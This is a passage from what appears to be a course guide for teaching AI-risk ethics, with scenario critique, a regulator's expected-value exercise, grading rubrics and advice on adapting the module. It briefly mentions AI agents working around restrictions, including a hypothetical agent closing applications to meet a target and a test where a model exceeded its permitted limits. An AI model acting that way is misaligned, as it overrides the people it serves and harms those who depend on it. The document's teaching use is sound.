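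Another group labels each step with the evidence for it and looks for the weakest one. Students might accept that an agent would close applications to meet its target, since agents have already worked around restrictions, but doubt that a university would keep no staff who could make a payment by hand. The group that wrote the scenario then has to defend that step, change it or admit that it is a guess. Finally, both groups write a version in which the same agent helps students, and identify the decision that changed the outcome, such as letting students appeal to a person.

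The third session is about deciding while people still disagree. Students take the role of a regulator who can delay a powerful new AI system for a year. In this invented case, the delay would cost 10,000 lives because the system would have accelerated medical research. It would also remove a small share of the risk of extinction. The class uses both medians from the forecasting tournament and calculates

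expected lives saved = probability of extinction × share of the risk removed × 8 billion

| Share of the risk removed | Lives saved if the risk is 0.38% | Lives saved if the risk is 3% | Compared with 10,000 lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | 30,400 | 240,000 | Both estimates favour delay |
| A ten-thousandth | 3,040 | 24,000 | The estimates point in opposite directions |
| A hundred-thousandth | 304 | 2,400 | Both estimates count against delay |

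The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, but they lead to different decisions only in the middle row. Students can therefore sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk, and they learn to check whether a disagreement affects the decision before trying to resolve it.

Students then discuss what the calculation omits. Delay might increase the danger if a less careful company gets ahead. Some students will object that a regulator must not sacrifice identifiable patients for a tiny reduction in a disputed risk, and others will say that the patients are no more real than everyone else who might die. Each student writes a decision privately before the discussion and another after it, so that nobody has to change their mind in public. The teacher collects both but doesn't grade them, and gives an opinion only at the end.

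For the assignment, each student writes about 1,500 words on one claim about the future of AI and advises a particular person, such as a hospital manager or a legislator, on what to do about it. This is a shorter version of the final project in the Texas course, where students wrote three to five pages on an AI technology, assessed one of its risks in depth and used at least six sources. Four sources are enough here, and at least one should disagree with the student's conclusion.

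| What the teacher marks | Share of the grade |
|---|---|
| The student states the claim precisely enough for someone to check it | 15% |
| The student reports the evidence accurately and says what kind it is | 30% |
| The student gives the best opposing argument in a form its supporters would accept | 25% |
| The advice follows from the evidence and from values the student has stated | 20% |
| The student says what new evidence would change the advice | 10% |

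Students earn no marks for reaching a particular conclusion, but they lose marks for accuracy if they call a forecast a recorded event. Before grading, the teacher can write two short model answers that reach opposite conclusions and would both earn full marks. A teacher who can't write one of them has either chosen a settled claim or doesn't understand that side well enough to grade it.

### Fitting the module to the course

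Few required professional ethics courses can spare three sessions. Planners could keep the card sorting and combine it with a decision that graduates may soon face, such as whether an AI agent may change a customer's records without a person's approval. Only one card would cover extinction. The assignment could become a two-page memo to a manager who wants to give the agent more authority, in which students must use evidence to support or oppose the plan.

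An ethics module inside a technical course may have only one session, so it should use the system that students are already studying. In a course on AI agents, students could spend 20 minutes sorting claims about agents and the rest of the session looking for flaws in a short scenario about an agent they have built. Because they know how it works, their objections will be more precise than any they could make about a superintelligence. In a machine learning course, students could sort claims about hiring software, and the module needn't mention speculative risks.

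A philosophy seminar could spend several weeks on each stage. Students could label the evidence for every premise of a published argument about loss of control, instead of inventing a scenario. They could then spend a week on whether the risk outweighs present harms, with one reading that compares expected deaths and one that rejects the comparison. The seminar is also the best place to discuss the epistemic criterion itself. Students could debate whether their teacher was right to leave the extinction claim open and whether the reading list leaned to one side.

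In a general AI literacy course, most of the time should go to the first stage, using news stories instead of cards. Students also need to practice deciding whom to trust by asking what a speaker is an expert in, whether other experts agree, and who gains if people believe the claim. The regulator's calculation is optional. For the assignment, students could rewrite three alarming or reassuring headlines to match the evidence. For example, "AI goes rogue" might become "AI model went beyond its permitted limits in 9 of 43 test runs".
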